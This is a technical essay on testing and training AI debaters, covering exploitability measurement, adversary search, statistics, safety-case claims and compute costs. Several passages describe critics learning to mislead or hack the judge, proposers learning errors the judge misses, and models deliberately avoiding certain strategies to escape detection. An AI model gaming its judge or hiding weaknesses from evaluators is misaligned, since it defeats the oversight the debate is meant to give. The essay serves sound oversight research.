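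A tournament between checkpoints can be just as misleading. Suppose a training run has stored critics that check the algebra (C) and critics that attack the wording (W), but every stored proposer is rigorous (R). The best stored critic against R is W, which holds acceptance to 0.4, and no stored proposer does better against W. The pair R and W therefore looks unexploitable in the tournament. But a proposer that learns to be slick (S) raises acceptance against W from 0.4 to 0.7, so the pair's true exploitability is 0.3.

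The population also gives a false value for the game. Because neither side can improve within the population, 0.4 looks like the most a proposer can guarantee, but the true value is 0.55. A developer would therefore miss the rigorous proposer's shortfall of 0.15 as well as the critic's shortfall.

Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, tested this kind of measurement in games where they could compute exact best responses. Some strategies that were highly exploitable in the full game looked fairly safe when the only opponents were strategies that the training methods had generated. The size of the error differed between methods, enough to make fictitious play's strategies look less exploitable than another method's when they were actually more exploitable. A developer who compared two ways of training debaters by pooling their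 checkpoints in one tournament could also rank them in the wrong order. AlphaStar's relative population performance and DeepMind's heatmap of neighbouring checkpoints can miss weaknesses for the same reason.

Debaters from a separate run may know strategies that the first run never found. For example, if another run had discovered slickness, its proposers would immediately expose the critic that always attacks the wording. But runs that start from the same model and face the same judge may well miss the same strategies. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters in four runs but report cross-play only within one run.

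A strong opponent may also be a poor exploiter. An equilibrium critic in the toy debate holds every proposer to exactly 0.55, so matches against it can't distinguish a proposer that is always slick from one that is unexploitable. Timbers and colleagues found a similar effect in Leduc poker. They trained a player that was slightly more exploitable than one acting at random, then matched it against a player very close to equilibrium, which won only 30% of what a best response would have won.

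### Searching for a winning reply

Best-of-N search, which picks the most damaging of N sampled critiques, adapts to the debater under test but can miss rare ones. If the model writes the winning critique once in a thousand attempts, 50 samples will include it about 5% of the time.

The search can also overstate exploitability if the judge's verdicts are noisy. Suppose the judge gives eight yes-or-no verdicts on each of 50 critiques, and its true acceptance rate is 50% no matter which critique it reads. The lowest of the 50 averages will typically be about 12%, so the search will seem to cut acceptance by 38 percentage points through luck alone. Scoring the chosen critique again with fresh verdicts removes this error.

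Longer debates make the search expensive. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per question on debater calls when debates included a rebuttal. Without rebuttals, the search would need about a twentieth as many calls.

### Training a new adversary

Training an adversary with reinforcement learning against the frozen debater can make a rare but effective reply more common. Timbers and colleagues tested adversaries trained this way in games where the true exploitability is known. With neural networks, their method found 86% to 97% of that exploitability in Leduc poker and liar's dice.

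In a much larger poker game, the adversary recovered 99% against a player that acts at random but only 69% against one that always calls. A simpler method based on poker knowledge recovered 65% against the random player and 99% against the one that always calls. Neither method was better against both players, which is a reason to try more than one.

New adversaries often find weaknesses that ratings don't reflect, as the attacks on KataGo did. An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning* tested the policy with the highest Elo rating from each of several two-player training methods. A newly trained opponent eventually beat each one more than half the time.

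The same approach works with language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a game called Trust-and-Split. The learner did badly at first and began to exploit its opponent only after about 50 training steps, so a developer who stopped the test at step 40 would have found no weakness.

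Some searches fail however long they run. In chess, the adversaries of Timbers and colleagues beat an early version of their AlphaZero agent but none of the versions saved after twice as much training or more. The agent was certainly beatable, because it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. The researchers think the adversary had nothing to learn from because it never won a game. A critic that starts out losing every debate could have the same problem, although a judge that reports probabilities would reward it for coming closer to winning.

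All these tests therefore give at best a lower bound on exploitability, and a failed search is weak evidence that the debater is hard to exploit unless the developer knows that the searcher is strong. To test the searcher, a developer could fine-tune a copy of the proposer to make a particular kind of error that the judge tends to miss without help, then see whether the search finds it. Success would show only that the searcher can find weaknesses of that kind.

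### A test protocol for debaters

A test of a trained debater could run as follows:

1. Freeze the debater, the judge and the rules, including any word limits. Set aside questions on which no new critic will train.
2. Train fresh critics against the frozen proposer from several starting points, such as the model before debate training, the debater's own latest critic and a model from another developer. State the budget as a share of the compute used to train the debater. For comparison, the cyclic attack on KataGo took 14%.
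3. Pick the best critic on half of the reserved questions and measure its gain over the debater's usual critic on the other half.
4. Plot the gain against compute for each starting point.
5. Repeat the test with fresh proposers against the frozen critic.

The pair's exploitability is the sum of the gains in the two roles. For the pair R and W in the toy debate, a fresh critic gains nothing and a fresh proposer gains 0.3. If the debater plays both roles with one set of weights, a frozen copy can serve as the opponent while another copy trains.

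The final gain depends on the budget. If the plotted curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the true exploitability is probably well above the measured figure. The plot also shows how hard the debater is to exploit. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one losing line and a player that always resigns have the same exploitability, though learning to beat the first takes far longer. Running the test on several checkpoints would show whether training makes the debater less exploitable. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player version, opponents trained against later checkpoints won less than those trained against earlier ones.

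### How many debates the test needs

If a debater wins with probability p, its measured win rate over n independent debates has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 512, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. The pair's exploitability is the difference between two win rates, so with 512 debates for each, its standard error is about 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 6 points either way. A test of this size would easily detect an exploitability of 0.3 but would probably miss one of 0.03. Reducing the standard error of each win rate to half a point takes 10,000 debates per rate.

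Repeating a debate on the same question gives less information than debating a new question. If the 512 debates consist of eight on each of 64 questions, and all eight always end the same way, the standard error is 6.3 points instead of 2.2. Kenton and colleagues note that a proper correction would combine the results for each question first.

Picking the best of several critics biases its measured gain upward. If ten critics are equally good and each plays 512 debates, the best will look about 3.4 points better than it is. The protocol therefore uses one half of the questions to pick the critic and the other half to measure its gain.

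*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) used a split of this kind to test language models on matching pennies, in which one player wants the two players' choices to match and the other wants them to differ. For each prompt, the study used half of the model's replies to choose an opponent's best action and the other half to score it. Without access to a randomiser, the six models gave such opponents gains of 16% to 56% of their equilibrium payoff. With a randomiser, the measured gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 was −1.5%, but the study could not rule out a gain of as much as 14.3% for an opponent who knew the model's exact choice probabilities. Sampling error can thus hide considerable exploitability even in a game with two options per player.

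### Losing reward and losing truth

Exploitability concerns only reward. An overseer also needs to know how often the proposer is wrong or the judge reaches the wrong verdict. A debater can have low exploitability and high error rates, or the reverse. In the toy debate, the unexploitable proposer is slick half the time, while the always rigorous one is exploitable. The proposers trained by Wells and colleagues resembled the rigorous one, in that they solved more problems but the judge rejected more of their correct solutions.

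When the correct answers are known, a developer can measure correctness directly with the proposer's accuracy and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). A frozen proposer answers before the critic responds, so a fresh critic can't change its accuracy. But the critic can raise or lower the judge's MCC, as this invented example with 80 correct and 20 incorrect answers shows.

| Critic | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Proposer's win rate | Judge's MCC |
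|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual critic | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74% | 0.27 |
| Fresh critic that exposes errors | 64 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 64% | 0.67 |
| Fresh critic that misleads the judge | 54 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 64% | 0.15 |

Both fresh critics gain 10 points, so they give the same lower bound on exploitability. However, the first result shows that the usual critic was missing real errors, while the second shows that the judge can be manipulated. More critic training could address the first problem, and a better judge or stricter rules could address the second.

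Fresh proposers need the same check. If one wins more debates against the frozen critic and is also more accurate, the original proposer had more to learn. If it wins more while its accuracy falls, it has found errors that neither the critic nor the judge catches, and the original proposer could learn to make them too with further training. On questions without known answers, a developer would see the same rise in reward in both cases.

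### What the tests could add to a safety case

In their 2025 safety case sketch for the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl and colleagues support the requirement of an approximate global equilibrium with three narrower claims: efficient models that play such an equilibrium exist, training has settled at a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium is also global. They expect a mathematical proof of the first claim, and tests of a particular debater can't replace that proof.

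The protocol can also help test whether training has settled and whether the equilibrium is only local. If a critic that continues from its latest weights soon finds a large gain, training has not settled. Critics from other starting points may find large gains with strategies far from the current ones, which would show that the equilibrium is only local. Finding no large gain would be evidence against these problems only for the critics and budgets that the developer tried.

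The hardest case is a model that deliberately avoids exploring certain strategies, because a fresh critic built from the same model may avoid them too. Brown and colleagues found that a critic taught to defer to falsehoods on one topic recovered only slowly, even with a perfect judge, and was still improving when training ended. Buhl and colleagues suggest estimating what a model could have found by sampling many outputs from a trusted model, but that model may be too weak to write the best replies. They call the lack of guarantees about exploration a major gap. They also lack good evidence that training avoids a more ordinary failure, getting stuck at a local optimum.

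Precision is another obstacle. The prover-estimator theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues can require each player to be within about 0.00004 of its best payoff. If payoffs varied as much as yes-or-no verdicts, getting a standard error that small would take about 160 million debates. The theorem also assumes an estimator that responds almost optimally to every possible prover, but a developer can test it against only a few. For now, the tests could show that a debater is too exploitable for the safety case, but they could not establish that it is close enough to equilibrium.

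## Which training regimes carry over to debaters, and what they cost

No published experiment appears to have trained language-model debaters against a pool of past checkpoints or against dedicated exploiters. Opponent pools are still used elsewhere, such as in racing. The agents in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draw 75% of their opponents from their own past checkpoints, about 55 of which accumulate during training. The rest come from a fixed set of 20 policies, four of which learned only to drive fast laps alone.

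Some debate and prover experiments reuse text from earlier models. Arnesen and colleagues pooled speeches from two generations of debaters, and Kirchner and colleagues trained each verifier on solutions from all earlier provers. Saved text is enough for a verifier, which only scores it, but a pool of opponents for debaters has to contain the old debaters themselves.

The closest thing to a league of language models comes from programming. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trained four teachers, which write short programming puzzles, and four students, which solve them. All eight are adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the same frozen 7-billion-parameter model. A Python interpreter checks the solutions. A teacher's reward is the share of the student's attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail, so teachers gain nothing by writing impossible puzzles.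 An adapted version of AlphaStar's prioritised matchmaking rule favours evenly matched pairs. Every ten steps, altered copies or blends of the strongest members replace the weakest quarter.

### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Opponents in training | Weights | Order of updates | Source of reward | Test of exploitability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Current version | Shared by both debaters | Debaters and judge together | Judge that is also training | Matches between checkpoints | Judge improved, mainly through its own training |
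| Arnesen and colleagues | Current version, with speeches pooled over two rounds | Shared | Both sides together | Frozen judge | Tournament between checkpoints | Judge 4 points more accurate |
| Wells and colleagues | Current version | Shared | Both roles together | Frozen judge | None reported | Proposer improved, verdicts got worse |
| Kenton and colleagues | Current version | Shared | Both roles together | Frozen judge | Cross-play between nearby checkpoints | Proposer improved, verdicts held up for much longer |
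| Kirchner and colleagues | All past provers for the verifier, latest verifier for the prover | Separate, but helpful and sneaky provers share | In turns | Known answers and the verifier | New sneaky provers against a frozen verifier | Verifier became harder to fool |
| Guan and Hou | Current version | Separate | Estimator every iteration, prover every fifth | Oracle model | None reported | Neither player clearly learned |
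| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Current members of a population | Separate adapters on a shared base | All together | Python interpreter | Ratings within the population | Better benchmark scores than a single model |

In the four debate experiments at the top of the table, every debater trained against the current version of its own model. Only Kirchner and colleagues trained fresh adversaries, and those attacked a verifier. We can't tell from the table which regime works best, because the experiments also differ in their models, tasks and judges.

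The *PopuLoRA* result is weaker evidence for populations than it first appears. The population's members averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench and 38.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 17.3% and 34.1% for a single model that set and solved its own puzzles. But one teacher paired with one student also beat the single model on most benchmarks, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the teacher and student roles matters most. Each member also received as much training as the single model, so the population received eight times as much in total.

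The single model drifted towards puzzles it could easily solve, even though its puzzle-setting role was rewarded more for harder ones. By step 100, one of its puzzles was a program that multiplies a number by three. Debaters that share weights could similarly stop opposing each other, although DeepMind's critic became more adversarial during training.

### What reading the opponent changes

In the two-turn form of debate, the critic reads the whole solution before attacking it and only private reasoning is hidden, whereas AlphaStar's players saw little of what their opponents were doing. In principle, each solution then has a most damaging critique, and the proposer should write the solution that holds up best against its most damaging critique. Neither player needs to randomise, so the equilibrium mixture that PSRO computes is much less useful. But a critic with limited capacity may not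 recognise what kind of solution it is facing, and then mixing matters, as in the toy debate. Mixing also matters when debaters write their speeches at the same time, as Arnesen and colleagues' debaters did.

The order of moves also affects which opponents are worth storing. A critic can adapt to the proposer's solution, but the proposer has to commit to that solution without information about which critic will respond. The proposer also most needs to be hard to exploit, because only its answer reaches users. Both are reasons to devote more resources to varied critics than to varied proposers.

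Training against a varied population can produce one network that adapts to its opponent. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) has access to its opponent's play in earlier hands, and it trains against a rated league, hand-written weak players and its own past checkpoints. A debater gets similar information by reading the other side's argument, so a single critic trained against many proposers might replace a mixture of specialists. AlphaStar's league also produced one network that could face every opponent, and in this respect it suits debate better than PSRO.

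Old proposers would also give the critic more real errors to find. Suppose the current proposer is right 95% of the time. A critic that debates only this proposer can expose a wrong answer in 5% of its debates, and can win the rest only by getting a correct answer rejected. If half of its debates are against an early checkpoint that is right 60% of the time, the share of debates with a wrong answer rises to 22.5%. Training then rewards honest checking more often, which might prevent the cycle Irving and colleagues feared, in which critics forget how to catch lies. However, the old errors may be too obvious to teach the critic much about subtle ones.

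### One pretrained model behind every player

Debaters in a population would normally start from the same pretrained model, so they are likely to overlook the same arguments. AlphaStar had a similar problem and used human games to steer its agents towards different strategies. For debaters, prompts could provide some of this variety by assigning one critic to look for unjustified steps, another for arithmetic errors and a third for misread questions. But reinforcement learning may override the prompts, as it did when DeepMind's critic ignored an instruction to confirm correct solutions.

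Models from several developers would probably be more varied, but they could not run as adapters on one base model, which is why the *PopuLoRA* population needs few computing resources. They would also need a different judge if the current one came from the same family as any of the debaters. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate a verifier's mistakes when the two models are closely similar.

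### When an exploiter finds a flaw in the judge

StarCraft's rules determine who wins, so when one of AlphaStar's exploiters wins reliably, the main agent has a weakness to fix. In debate, a judge picks the winner, so an exploiter can also win by taking advantage of the judge's errors. For example, an exploiter trained as a critic may learn a way of writing that makes the judge reject almost any solution, including a flawless one.

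Whether training against such a critic helps depends on how its trick affects right and wrong answers. Suppose the critic in the toy debate finds a third attack, a judge hack that lowers acceptance more than checking the algebra or attacking the wording does. The table below shows three possibilities.

| Rigorous answers accepted under the hack | Slick answers accepted under the hack | What the proposer learns |
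|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | To be always rigorous |
| 10% | 25% | To be always slick |
| 20% | 20% | Nothing, because both kinds of answer do equally well |

The hack is the critic's best response in every case, and the pair can reach zero exploitability. In the first case, the hack makes the proposer more honest than it was at the original equilibrium, where it was slick half the time. In the second, training against the exploiter teaches the proposer to write worse answers. A developer tracking only exploitability and win rates could not tell these cases apart.

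A rebuttal gives the proposer a chance to learn a real defence, such as pointing out that the critic has not named a specific error. But the proposer may also learn the same tricks, as it did under DeepMind's weakened judge.

The training method can also spread the trick. If an exploiter shares weights with the model to be deployed, that model learns the trick directly. In a population like the one in *PopuLoRA*, members are copied based on their ratings, so a critic that hacks the judge would become a parent of new critics. AlphaStar's design avoids both problems because each exploiter has its own weights and the main agents only play against it. A main agent could still discover the same trick on its own.

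A developer could test each new exploiter on questions with known answers before letting other debaters train against it. If the judge still accepts correct solutions clearly more often than incorrect ones, training against that exploiter should favour correct answers. If not, the exploiter's transcripts are more useful for improving the judge or the rules, for example by tightening word limits. Kirchner and colleagues already use their sneaky provers' solutions to retrain the verifier. A trick that is harmless on mathematics problems might still do damage on open-ended questions, which can't be tested this way.

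### The case for populations and the case for regularised self-play

Training against a population can reduce forgetting and improve exploration. In AlphaStar's ablations, mixing past opponents into self-play barely changed the agent's rating but greatly reduced forgetting. Exploiters can also steer games into situations that self-play rarely reaches, and KataGo lost in such situations. Neither benefit requires a payoff table or an equilibrium solver.

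Regularised self-play has the better evidence, from Rudolph and colleagues' exact calculations of exploitability, and it doesn't need stored opponents. In debate, a KL penalty towards the starting model also limits how far the players can drift towards strange text that fools the judge, but nobody knows how strong the penalty should be for debaters.

A penalty dampens cycles, while exploiters look for weaknesses that training has missed. The debate experiments so far have shown a lot of judge hacking, which neither method removes by itself. The experiments have shown no clear cycling, but they were poor tests for slow cycles. A developer can combine the two methods, because a penalised debater can also train against stored opponents.

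### What a population of debaters would cost

Wells and colleagues trained their debaters on Tinker, a Thinking Machines service that trains adapters for open-weight models. The company's *Models & Pricing* lists separate prices for reading, generating and training on text. Wells and colleagues' estimate for one training step of 512 four-turn debates breaks down as follows.

| Activity | Tokens per step | Price per million tokens | Cost |
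|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts and earlier turns | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Writing arguments and private reasoning | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Training | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

The total is $2.64 per step, rounded to about $2.50, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. The estimate assumes that every piece of writing reaches the 768-token limit, and it doesn't include the cost of the judge.

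If PSRO starts with one proposer and one critic and adds one of each in every iteration, ten iterations require twenty best-response runs, which cost $5,000 at $250 each. This estimate is probably somewhat high, because a best-response run trains only one of the two roles and so needs about half the training tokens. With that correction, each step costs about $1.92, and the twenty runs cost about $3,800.

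The final population has eleven policies in each role, which makes 121 pairings. Playing 512 debates without training costs $1.20, so a payoff table with 512 debates per pairing costs about $145. With 10,000 debates per pairing, enough for a standard error of half a point, the table would cost about $2,800. At 512 debates per pairing, the table would cost more than training only after about 415 iterations, so training is the larger expense for any population of a realistic size.

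The same prices give rough costs for the other regimes.

| Regime | What it involves | Cost of the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | One run of 100 steps | $250 |
| Self-play with stored opponents | The same run, with half of each role's debates against past checkpoints | About $310 |
| Self-play with two exploiters | The same run, plus a critic and a proposer trained to beat the main debater | About $630 |
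| PSRO | Ten iterations and a payoff table | $3,900 to $5,100 |
| Exploitability test | Fresh critics and fresh proposers, each from three starting points | About $1,150 |

Training against stored opponents takes more compute because only one side learns from each debate. If each role is to learn from 512 debates per step, half of them against stored opponents, the step needs 768 debates instead of 512. The amount of training stays the same, so total compute rises by only 23%. Most of this increase would disappear under DeepMind's prefix-then-diverge scheme, because each debate there trains only one turn anyway.

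A KL penalty also adds a cost, because the starting model has to score the text that the debaters train on. This would add about $0.48 per step at the reading price, or $1.44 if the training program requests the scoring, which Thinking Machines then bills at the training price.

A fair test of PSRO should give self-play the same budget, because comparing PSRO with a single $250 self-play run would mostly measure the effect of spending more. For the price of ten PSRO iterations, a developer could run self-play for about 2,000 steps or repeat a short run twenty times with different settings.

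### How the total grows

Wells and colleagues used a fairly small model, short debates and a very tight limit on private reasoning. The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the $5,000 estimate for the twenty PSRO runs.

| Change | Approximate cost of twenty runs |
|---|---|
| None | $5,000 |
| Every piece of writing is twice as long | $10,000 |
| Eight visible turns instead of four | $10,000 |
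| The judge writes 3,000 words per verdict and gives eight verdicts per debate | $15,000 |
| Each player has 10,000 tokens of private reasoning | $21,000 |
| Sixteen visible turns | $25,000 |
| The model uses ten times as many parameters per token | $50,000 |

The last row assumes that prices rise in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses per token. Wells and colleagues warn that a larger or newer model can easily multiply the cost by ten. The changes compound, so a model ten times as large with 10,000 tokens of private reasoning would cost about $200,000.

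Each added turn costs more than the last because the debaters reread the earlier turns first. Going from four turns to eight roughly doubles the cost, and going from eight to sixteen multiplies it by 2.4. These figures ignore Thinking Machines' discount on text its system has recently read, which would reduce the growth, but the company also charges more for training on very long texts.

The judge's writing could cost nearly twice as much as the debaters'. In DeepMind's single-player baseline, the judge's visible assessments started at about 3,000 words, and DeepMind collected eight verdicts for every debate. That is roughly 32,000 tokens per debate, seven times what Wells and colleagues' debaters write. At the debaters' price per token, the judge's writing would add $4.90 to each step and raise the cost of the payoff table from $145 to about $740.

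All these estimates also assume that 100 steps are enough to find a good response. Wells and colleagues' critic began to mislead the judge after about 50 steps, so 100 may be enough to find an obvious trick, but finding a subtle weakness could take far longer.

### Compared with AlphaStar and best-of-N search

AlphaStar's league used about 16,900 chip-days. At an assumed price of $1 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $405,000, or 80 times the $5,000 estimate for debate. Much of the difference is because the debate estimate includes far less training. Its twenty runs produce about a million debates in total, while each of AlphaStar's twelve agents played 16,000 matches at a time for 44 days. Debaters also start from a language model that can already argue, so they may need less training than StarCraft agents, but no experiment has shown how much less.

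The $5,000 for PSRO would pay for only ten questions of Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N search, at about $500 each plus $3 for the judge. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 24 times as much per piece of writing as Wells and colleagues' debaters. But the cost of the search also grows much faster with the length of the debate, and would rise to about $10,000 per question if each rebuttal needed 20 possible replies. The search must also be repeated for every new question, while a trained debater can answer any number of them.

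### Ways to save

Adapters make it practical to keep many debaters. A full copy of a 30-billion-parameter model takes about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing 55 checkpoints, the number the racing agents accumulated, would take about 3.3 terabytes. Each adapter in *PopuLoRA* takes tens of megabytes, so 55 of them at 50 megabytes each would take less than 3 gigabytes.

Adapters can also save time, because the base model can process text for many of them at once. Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured the time per step on one machine with eight H100 GPUs and estimated how long 200 steps would take.

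| Set-up | Adapters in training | Hours for 200 steps | Time relative to one adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 61 | 1.00 |
| Four teachers and four students | 8 | 80 | 1.31 |
| Eight teachers and eight students | 16 | 110 | 1.81 |

A developer who rents the machine by the hour would pay 31% more to train eight adapters than to train one, but a developer who pays by the token, as Wells and colleagues did, would still pay about eight times as much. The saving suggests that a single adapter left much of the machine idle, so a larger run that already kept it busy would save less. PSRO saves less than a league because each iteration has to wait for the previous one, leaving only two policies to train at a time.

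It is uncertain whether adapters learn as well as full models in debate. Kenton and colleagues updated all their model's weights, and their verdicts held up much better than Wells and colleagues', but the two experiments differed in many other ways.

Sharing one set of weights between the proposer and the critic saves memory but does not reduce the number of debates against stored opponents, since each role still needs its own opponents. It can also cause training for one role to interfere with the other. Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. Separate adapters for the two roles would avoid this interference and use almost no extra memory.

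Warm starts, where each new policy continues from the last one, could save more. If they cut training from 100 steps to 25, the twenty PSRO runs would cost $1,250. In *PopuLoRA*, new members made by altering or blending old ones recovered their parents' level within 10 to 20 steps. That shows only that they kept what their parents had learned, and new behaviour would still require further training. Warm starts also make the population less varied, which is why AlphaStar's main exploiters restarted so often. A reasonable compromise would be to continue training the main debater and restart the critics that search for its weaknesses.

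Training fewer opponents saves more money than keeping fewer in the payoff table, which is already cheap. Saved checkpoints from the main run need no extra training, whereas each fresh critic costs about $190 to train at Wells and colleagues' prices. Two opponents were enough in one of Czempin and Gleave's games. A developer could start with a few past checkpoints and one fresh critic, and pay for a second critic only if the first finds a weakness that the checkpoints missed.
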